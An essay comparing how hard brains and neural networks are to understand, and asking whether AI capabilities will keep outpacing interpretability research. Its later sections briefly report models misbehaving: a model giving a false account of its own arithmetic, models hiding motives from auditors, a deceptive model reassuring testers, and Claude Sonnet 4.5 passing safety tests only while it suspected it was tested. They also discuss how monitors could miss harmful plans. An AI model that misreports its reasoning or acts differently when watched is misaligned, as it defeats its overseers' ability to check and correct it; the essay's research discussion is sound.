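Brains have to save energy, and a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero pulses. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) argues that these two facts push neurons towards representing one thing each. Suppose two neurons have to represent the brightness of a light and the loudness of a sound, which vary independently between 0 and 1. If one neuron represents brightness and the other loudness, each has an average activity of 0.5, for a total of 1.

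The neurons could instead represent the sum and the difference, each multiplied by 0.71 so that the signals vary as much as before. The sum has an average activity of 0.71. The difference would range from −0.71 to 0.71, so its neuron must add 0.71 to keep its activity from going below zero, which makes its average 0.71 too. The total is 1.41, or 41% more activity for the same information. The neurons would also be harder to interpret.

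Mixing can give a lower total if brightness and loudness nearly always go together. If they never differ by more than 0.1, the second neuron only has to add 0.07, and the total falls to 0.78. Whittington and Dorrell use conditions like these to explain when an animal's neurons specialise.

They also argue that single neurons can reveal an algorithm. In one example, a small network has to respond when exactly one of two inputs is on, and a third input also signals the answer. When this third signal is strong, the network relies on it and uses two units. When it is weak, the network uses four units, one for each combination of the first two inputs. Anyone who looks at the units can tell which method the network has learned. Whittington and Dorrell found that the energy each solution requires could explain the switch.

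They conclude that the brain is "a more interpretable neural network than often thought", but also say their thesis is a long way from substantiated. Much of the evidence comes from areas involved in memory and planning, and far less from vision, where nobody knows the algorithm. The example with light and sound has as many neurons as things to represent, and a brain with more things to represent than neurons might still overlap their representations. Engineers can also give artificial networks the same constraints, and many networks already use units that cannot go below zero.

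Lillicrap and Kording mention that strong modularity and high noise might also make brains easier to understand. If separate parts do separate jobs, researchers can study them one at a time. A noisy system cannot depend on fine details of its activity. But artificial networks can become modular too, as Dobs's face and object units did.

Related animals inherited similar brain areas and cell types from shared ancestors, so neuroscientists can learn something about human brains by studying mice. Language models also share a history of sorts, since most use the transformer and learn from similar text, but researchers don't yet know how similar their internal mechanisms are.

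People also know from experience roughly what it is like to remember a face or change a plan, which gives neuroscientists an idea of what to look for. A volunteer in a brain scanner can tell the truth and then lie on request, so researchers know which recordings were made during a lie. But experience can mislead neuroscientists, because the brain may not be divided into the categories we use, such as "memories" and "decisions". Language models can describe themselves too, but one that had added two numbers by an unusual method said it had used the method taught in school.

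### Electrodes in the reward system

Quintin Pope's *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021) begins with a thought experiment. Aliens give researchers a collection of AI agents, some as clever as a rat and some as clever as a person. Each agent is unique, always running and impossible to copy. The researchers have a few decades and 1960s technology. They can insert at most ten electrodes into each agent, and every electrode is much larger than the circuits around it.

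In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found places in rats' brains where an electric current acts as a reward, and Robert Heath reported similar results in people in 1963. Pope writes that the method has worked in every vertebrate tested. Few people would expect researchers to find such a place in every artificial agent they studied. If such a crude tool worked on brains, brains may be easier to understand than artificial networks of the same size.

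Pope suggests several reasons. Neurons have sparse connections, so a brain benefits from representing "tree" in one place that other neurons can reach with a single connection. Long or widespread computations also use energy. Some artificial networks, by contrast, train with dropout, which randomly switches off units. If each unit has a 10% chance of being off, a network needs three units for "tree" to have a 99.9% chance that at least one is working. Pope also considers less favorable explanations, including selective publication and the much longer effort that has gone into studying brains.

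The reward experiments are weak evidence about brains as a whole. Dopamine neurons send a similar signal over wide areas, so a large electrode can influence that signal, but it could not target a particular plan or belief. Brains also have to keep working after injuries, and the redundancy this requires may make them respond well to crude stimulation. Pope counts useful control over behaviour as a form of interpretability, but knowing where to apply a current doesn't explain how the brain decides what is rewarding.

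Interpretability researchers have also caught up since 2021. Forcing one feature to stay active made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, which is at least as specific as making a rat press a lever. Pope's conclusion has held up better than the comparison. Evolution did nothing to make brains understandable, so engineers who try to make networks understandable should be able to do better. Cammarata's retrained version of InceptionV1 has a far more legible last layer, which suggests that they can.

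### Weighing the factors

For anyone who has the weights, artificial networks are probably easier to understand than brains of similar ability, mainly because researchers can run experiments on them in minutes instead of months and repeat them exactly. Engineers could also copy some of the features that may make brains easier to understand, such as sparse connections and limits on activity, but neuroscientists can't pause, copy or rerun a brain. Both problems are still hard, and people may not come to understand either system well.

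| Factor | Side it favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and changing every unit | Artificial networks | Strong, but only for people with access to the weights |
| Knowing every connection and its strength | Artificial networks | Strong, though the chip study found that this is not enough |
| Shared weights | Artificial networks | Strong for image networks, weaker for language models with millions of distinct units |
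| Optimised inputs | Artificial networks | Moderate for images, weak for text |
| An identical specimen for everyone | Artificial networks | Strong for open models, weak for closed models that companies soon replace |
| A known recipe | Artificial networks | Strong |
| Freedom to redesign the system | Artificial networks | Moderate, mostly from image networks |
| Incompressible knowledge of the world | Neither | Moderate as an obstacle to rebuilding, weak as an obstacle to answering particular questions |
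| Simple functions behind tangled mechanisms | Neither | Weak, mainly an argument from plausibility |
| Energy limits and firing that cannot be negative | Brains | Moderate for memory and planning, weak for vision |
| Modularity and noise | Brains, slightly | Weak, since artificial networks can be modular too |
| Shared evolutionary history | Brains | Moderate |
| Our own experience of having a mind | Brains | Weak, and the experience can mislead |
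| Early success with reward electrodes | Brains, slightly | Weak, since researchers can now steer artificial networks as well |

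## Does the historical gap predict that capabilities will keep outrunning interpretability?

A simple forecast follows from the history of AI and neuroscience:

1. Since the 1950s, engineers have improved artificial networks much faster than neuroscientists have explained brains.
2. Engineers could measure performance, so they could keep whatever worked without knowing why it worked. Neuroscientists had no comparable measure of explanation.
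3. AI developers and interpretability researchers are now in the same two positions.
4. Therefore, capabilities will keep outrunning interpretability.

Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people understand about how the models do it. They warn that this gap could widen as models grow.

### One system instead of two

The main weakness of this forecast is that the historical gap was between progress on two different systems. Engineers built artificial networks while neuroscientists studied brains, which are much harder to record and alter. The interpretability gap concerns a single system that its owners can fully access. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that neural networks are deterministic systems that people built. Understanding them should therefore be much easier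 than understanding living things, which biologists are still trying to do.

But AI companies keep replacing the models that interpretability researchers study, whereas the cat's visual cortex is still the organ that Hubel and Wiesel studied. Researchers could understand each model better than the last and still fall further behind if capabilities grew faster than their understanding.

A fairer version of the forecast is based only on artificial networks. AlexNet's inventors could read all its weights in 2012. Since then, learning systems have gone from naming the object in a photograph to helping mathematicians prove new theorems, and nobody can fully explain a leading model. This record supports the forecast, but it is short, and few people worked on interpretability for most of that time.

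### Rahimi, LeCun and alchemy

AI researchers have argued before about whether it matters that practice is ahead of theory. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google told the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He and Ben Recht, who were receiving an award for an earlier paper, complained that researchers adopted methods because they worked, without finding out why.

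*An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) explains how backpropagation's success can mislead people. Practitioners adjust a network's design until backpropagation can train it, so the designs that survive are the ones that suit backpropagation. Its success therefore does not mean that it has special powers of learning. A method that reduces the training error faster may even do worse on new examples.

One of the talk's examples turned out to be weaker than it seemed. A network had stopped working after a change in how the software rounded numbers. The new version rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1, which caused a division by zero, and Rahimi and Recht accepted that this was an ordinary bug. In other cases, just changing the order in which a computer added numbers could make training end with a very different result.

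LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison of machine learning with alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them, and gave the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer as examples. In his view, theorists prefer simple problems and take on a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He also thought that insisting on theory had done harm. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, although the networks worked, because nobody could guarantee that training would settle on a solution.

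In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said the problem was teaching, not a lack of theory. He thought simple experiments and theorems would help researchers explain their methods to newcomers, who saw the field as magic. The addendum likewise asked for "more effort in justification, not less invention". Both sides therefore agreed that understanding had fallen behind, and neither predicted that it would stay behind. If LeCun is right about theorists, AI's practical importance should by now be attracting many more of them.

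### Steam engines, anaesthetics and bombs

LeCun's list makes late theory look like a rule, but other technologies came about differently.

| Technology | First success | Main theory | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Thermodynamics, 1824 to about 1850 | Technology, by more than a century |
| General anaesthesia | Public operation under ether, 1846 | No agreed mechanism yet | Technology, by 180 years so far |
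| Powered flight | The Wright brothers, 1903 | Mathematical theory of lift, 1902 to 1918 | Mixed |
| Fission bomb | First test, 1945 | Explanation of fission, 1939 | Theory, by six years |
| Transistor | Bell Laboratories, 1947 | Quantum theory of semiconductors, 1931 | Theory, by 16 years |

Anyone can get the answer they want by choosing cases from this table. Steam and anaesthesia suggest that understanding will lag for a very long time, while the bomb and the transistor suggest that people usually understand a powerful technology before they have it. Nguyen (2026) writes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that reliable technology typically comes from theoretical understanding and that AI departs from this pattern. LeCun thinks that technology usually comes before understanding and that AI is following the usual pattern.

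The answer also depends on which theory counts. Radio preceded Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948, as LeCun says, but it followed James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves by about 30 years. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. The transistor came after the quantum theory of semiconductors, but radio operators were using crystal detectors, which are also semiconductor devices, decades before that theory.

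A technology can come before the theory that explains it when trials are easy to repeat and every small improvement is visible. A poor steam engine still pumps some water, so engineers could build one, improve it and build another. An atomic bomb with too little uranium doesn't explode at all, and enriching the uranium took a huge industrial effort, so nobody could have found the right design by tinkering. Neural networks are more like the steam engine, because engineers can measure even a slight fall in the loss.

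Anaesthesia seems to be the most discouraging case. Researchers have identified many of the proteins that anaesthetics act on, but they can't yet agree on how these effects end consciousness. That is a question about how brains work, so the case is not independent of the history that the forecast started from.

The steam engine is more encouraging in the long run, because a theory did arrive and engineers used it. But thermodynamics describes what all engines have in common, and a mechanic diagnosing a strange knock in one engine needs knowledge specific to that engine.

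### A mechanics of learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want a theory of neural networks similar to thermodynamics, which they call "learning mechanics", and think it has begun to appear. It would predict how training proceeds and how well the trained network performs, mostly from averages and totals, as physicists do with gases. They say researchers can measure everything that happens during training, so the main obstacle is the complexity of learning.

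Some of the theory already makes useful predictions. Engineers usually use a batch of several examples to calculate each change to a network's weights. Suppose a network trains for 1,000 steps with 256 examples in each batch and a learning rate of 0.1. If engineers double the batch size and the learning rate and halve the number of steps, the network still sees 256,000 examples, and its weights often follow nearly the same path. Engineers found this rule by experiment, and theorists later derived it by treating training as smooth movement with random jolts. For a more elaborate family of training methods, they derived a different rule, in which the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size.

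With ordinary settings, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, meaning that it has more units in each layer. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to adjust the settings so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Engineers can then search for it on a small network and use the answer on a large one, which saves a good deal of money. The mathematics describes what happens as the width grows without limit, and it does not fully explain why the method works so well at realistic sizes.

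Simon and colleagues are also encouraged by similarities between networks. Two image generators with different architectures can produce almost the same picture from the same random noise. If many different networks behave alike, the explanation should depend only on what they share, which makes it simpler than a full description of any one of them. However, how alike networks look depends on how researchers measure similarity, and nobody knows how far the resemblance extends.

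Theory reportedly plays little role in everyday deep learning practice as of 2026. Nguyen is cautious about predictions in deep learning, which typically hold only in settings close to the ones where researchers found them. In physics, by contrast, researchers found that the gravity that pulls objects to the ground also keeps the Moon in orbit.

Even a complete theory of this kind would mainly explain the training recipe and its overall results. Simon and colleagues say it should not aim to describe everything, and they compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Such a theory might explain why networks of a certain kind tend to learn certain features without showing whether a particular model is lying. It could still help researchers who study particular models decide which quantities to measure. A theory of deep learning may therefore arrive without closing the interpretability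 gap.

### Measuring understanding

To find out whether the gap is widening, researchers would have to measure both sides of it. Capability has public benchmarks and years of loss data. For understanding, there are only scattered results:

| Possible measure | Results so far | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a model's features found | About 30 million in 2024, perhaps out of a billion or more | Nobody knows the total, or whether these are the network's own features |
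| Share of units with a clear function | 1.7% in 2023, about 90% in 2026 | The two studies used different tests |
| Share of prompts explained | About a quarter in 2025 | Researchers judged their own success on one set of prompts |
| Computation apparently lost when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activity | About nine-tenths in 2024 | A good reconstruction may still be hard to explain |
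| Share of attempts in which an auditor finds a hidden motive | 12 to 15% in 2026 | Success depends on how well the researchers hid it |

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei suggested that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, or features. If so, the 30 million features were at most 3% of the total. But Cammarata's work has since raised doubts about whether such features are the right things to count.

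Lost computation is a useful measure because it puts understanding and capability in the same unit. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, complained that nearly all papers on sparse autoencoders reported increases in loss on an ordinary scale, which hides how bad some of them are. Under the 2020 scaling law, which has an exponent of 0.05, an increase in loss from 4.5 to 5.0 is like training the model with about an eighth of the computation. An increase of the same size from 1.5 to 2.0 is like using less than a three-hundredth.

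A series of such measurements could show whether the gap was growing. Suppose the reconstruction of one model's activity performs like a model trained with a tenth of the computation, and its successor's reconstruction performs like one trained with a twentieth. If the successor had 100 times as much computation, the second reconstruction would be equivalent to 50 times as much computation as the first. Researchers would have made a lot of progress, but the gap would have doubled from a factor of 10 to a factor of 20.

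Nobody has yet applied this measure consistently across successive leading models. In replies to Bushnaq, Leo Gao supported the idea but wanted a second score for how well people can explain when each feature is active. Nanda noted that the right scaling curve for converting loss into computation is usually hard to find. A perfect copy of the network would also get a perfect score without explaining anything.

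*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, proposes a standard that a mere copy would fail. When an AI system explains its advice to a family doctor, the explanation is good if it helps the doctor notice when the system is wrong, so persuading the doctor does not count in its favour. Researchers could measure this by counting how many of the system's errors doctors catch with and without the explanation. Repeating the test each year with the latest models would give them a curve to compare with the capability curves. At present they have five kinds of number, none measured consistently for more than a few years, so nobody can say how fast the gap is growing or even be sure that it is growing.

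### Forecasts and outcomes

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). He meant a check-up that would probably reveal a wide range of problems in even a very advanced model, such as a tendency to lie or seek power.

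Anthropic has between four weeks and 13 months left to meet its goal, depending on what "by 2027" means. It has not met it yet, since Lindsey does not consider the current tools reliable enough to be the main defence. The essay's forecast about capabilities looks closer to coming true. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and AI systems began proving famous conjectures in the second half of 2026.

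Interpretability has made more progress than its missed or unmet target suggests. In August 2025, Potts still had no success story in AI safety. The example that came to mind was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without any known help from interpretability. Less than a year later, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their translations of a model's activity to trace its unwanted replies in Russian to faulty training examples. That is close to what Potts had asked for, though answering in the wrong language is a fairly harmless fault.

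AI researchers in general expected slow progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey on whether typical leading systems in 2028 would correctly explain their own decision-making in terms people could understand, so that users could know the true reasons for the systems' choices.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 26% |
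| Unlikely (10–40%) | 35% |
| About even | 20% |
| Likely (60–90%) | 15% |
| Very likely (above 90%) | 5% |

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports 912 answers. Respondents were more hopeful about 2043, with a median answer of about an even chance that people will be able to trust at least some systems to explain their actions accurately. The two questions differ slightly, because "at least some" systems is an easier condition to meet than "typical" ones.

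The pessimists about 2028 look right so far. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added two numbers, which is the kind of explanation the question was meant to exclude. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Experts have often underestimated future AI capabilities. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of the problems in a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. But the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that its participants' combined forecasts for 2025 were about right for benchmarks.

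This doesn't show that experts are good at forecasting interpretability and bad at forecasting capabilities. We can check a capability forecast against a single benchmark score. Checking whether a tool detects "most model problems" would require a list of all the problems, including those nobody has found.

### AI agents as interpretability researchers

AI agents might close the gap by doing interpretability research much faster than people can. They have already done well at a related task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and compared the results on benchmarks. Their best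 methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours on the same benchmarks. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

These agents corrected behaviour without having to explain it, and they could use a benchmark to tell when they had succeeded. Explanations are harder to check. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a system that evaluates automated interpretability studies by checking whether each study followed its plan, whether its experiments can be repeated and whether its findings extend to new cases. The evaluating agents made errors, including claims about experiments that the code contradicted. The speaker argued that automation won't advance the field unless researchers also automate evaluation, and that they don't yet have a good way to evaluate the evaluating agents.

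*Prospects for Alignment Automation* is more hopeful but accepts the same condition: it expects AI to make useful progress on interpretability wherever software can verify the results. Descriptions of single units, like those agents wrote for Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), may meet this condition. A wrong description mispredicts when its unit fires, so agents can produce and reject descriptions in large numbers. No equally simple test exists yet for an explanation of why a model broke into another company's systems.

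The agents may also have to explain models more capable than themselves. In a November 2026 forum post, *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt argues that weaker models can do this because different models learn to represent the world in similar ways. That would help a great deal, but the argument relies on the resemblance between networks that Simon and colleagues describe, and the extent of that resemblance is still uncertain.

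Agents also speed up capability research, so automation closes the gap only if it helps interpretability more. For now it probably helps capabilities more, because agents can test a training recipe by its loss or a proof by running a proof checker, but they have no reliable automatic test for explanations. This is a better reason to expect the gap to last than anything in the history of neuroscience, because it concerns the systems that people are trying to explain. It would stop applying if somebody found such a test.

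### Paying for explanations

Some customers need explanations as well as accurate answers. Amodei points out that where the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, they can't use a system whose decisions nobody can explain. He expected Anthropic to gain a commercial advantage by selling interpretability to such industries, and encouraged competitors to invest in it too. Biologists want to know what patterns a model has found in DNA and proteins, because a correct prediction alone may teach them nothing. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, which The Information reported, suggest that at least one leading developer thinks the research is worth paying for.

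Understanding can also improve capabilities. Potts gives the example of Zeiler and Fergus, who used their study of a network's inner workings to design a better image classifier in 2013. Later researchers studied how transformers represent the position of each word and found ways to make them handle much longer texts. When explanations improve models, companies have the same reason to look for them as to buy more chips. However, customers may be satisfied with explanations that merely sound right, which companies can provide without closing the gap.

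### Faster models and silent reasoning

The gap could widen even if interpretability improves, because capabilities may be growing faster than before. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did in the years before. If researchers take a year to explain a model, a faster pace means more new models will have been released by the time they finish.

Researchers gained some understanding of models with little extra work by reading their written reasoning, which may become less informative as models do more of their thinking internally. If so, new tools would have to make up for that loss before they could add to what researchers understand.

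A new architecture could also make old tools less useful. The Goodfire results come from open transformers, and testingthewaters regrets that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether they apply to models with secret architectures. testingthewaters expects at least some of the work to carry over, perhaps until recurrent networks become the norm. Researchers who study a recurrent network have to follow activity that passes through the same units repeatedly. Barez and colleagues list applying interpretability methods beyond transformers as an open problem. But a new design doesn't always make interpretation harder. Cammarata's retrained image network became easier to interpret after engineers improved its design.

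### Spending and pace

All these forecasts treat the gap as outside AI developers' control, although developers decide how much to spend on capabilities and how much on interpretability. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. On this view, a wide gap reflects incentives more than the difficulty of understanding networks. A single company may be unable to change those incentives, but governments or an agreement between companies could.

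Amodei's position has moved in this direction. In 2025 he described AI progress as "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop". He hoped that export controls on chips would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years over China, some of which they could use to work on interpretability. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

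A 90-day delay is short compared with the five to ten years Amodei allowed for an "MRI for AI". It would give researchers time to examine one model with the tools they have, but not to invent a new kind of tool. A longer slowdown would help more if researchers used the time well and what they learned about existing models applied to later ones. Extra money would not be enough by itself either, because more researchers will not produce reliable explanations if nobody can tell which ones are right.

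### How much understanding safety needs

Interpretability doesn't have to keep pace with capabilities if a partial understanding is enough. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, Nanda thinks that if researchers can pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, that should help people "muddle through", provided they also use other methods.

Whether 90% is enough depends on what the tool is for. If the two figures are independent, a monitor has an 81% chance of detecting any one concept at a given moment. Suppose a harmful plan involves three concepts. If detecting any one of them sets off an alarm, the monitor would miss the plan only about 0.7% of the time. But if investigators need all three to understand the plan, they would succeed only 53% of the time. Incomplete tools are therefore better suited to raising alarms than to explaining what happened. The 0.7%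 and 53% figures hold only if the gaps are random, and a monitor may well miss related concepts together.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an older forum post, argues that interpretability may not be needed even for this, because whatever people want to do with it, they can probably do better without it. Anaesthesia gives some support to that view. It became much safer through better drugs, better training and monitoring of breathing and blood oxygen, while its mechanism remained unknown.

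The comparison fails for a model that might deceive people, because such a model could change its behaviour to reassure its testers, which a patient's blood oxygen doesn't do for an anaesthetist. Amodei compares testing a model for deceit by its behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. Early cryptography had a similar problem, because a cipher could seem to work while an enemy was reading every message. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares the field before Shannon and the invention of public-key cryptography in the 1970s to alchemy.

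If Potts were responsible for judging a model's risks, Potts would put most of the immediate effort into large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. Potts would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because Potts expects such tests to fail eventually as models operate in more important and more adversarial situations. There are already signs of this, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect score in its safety tests until researchers suppressed its suspicion that it was being tested.
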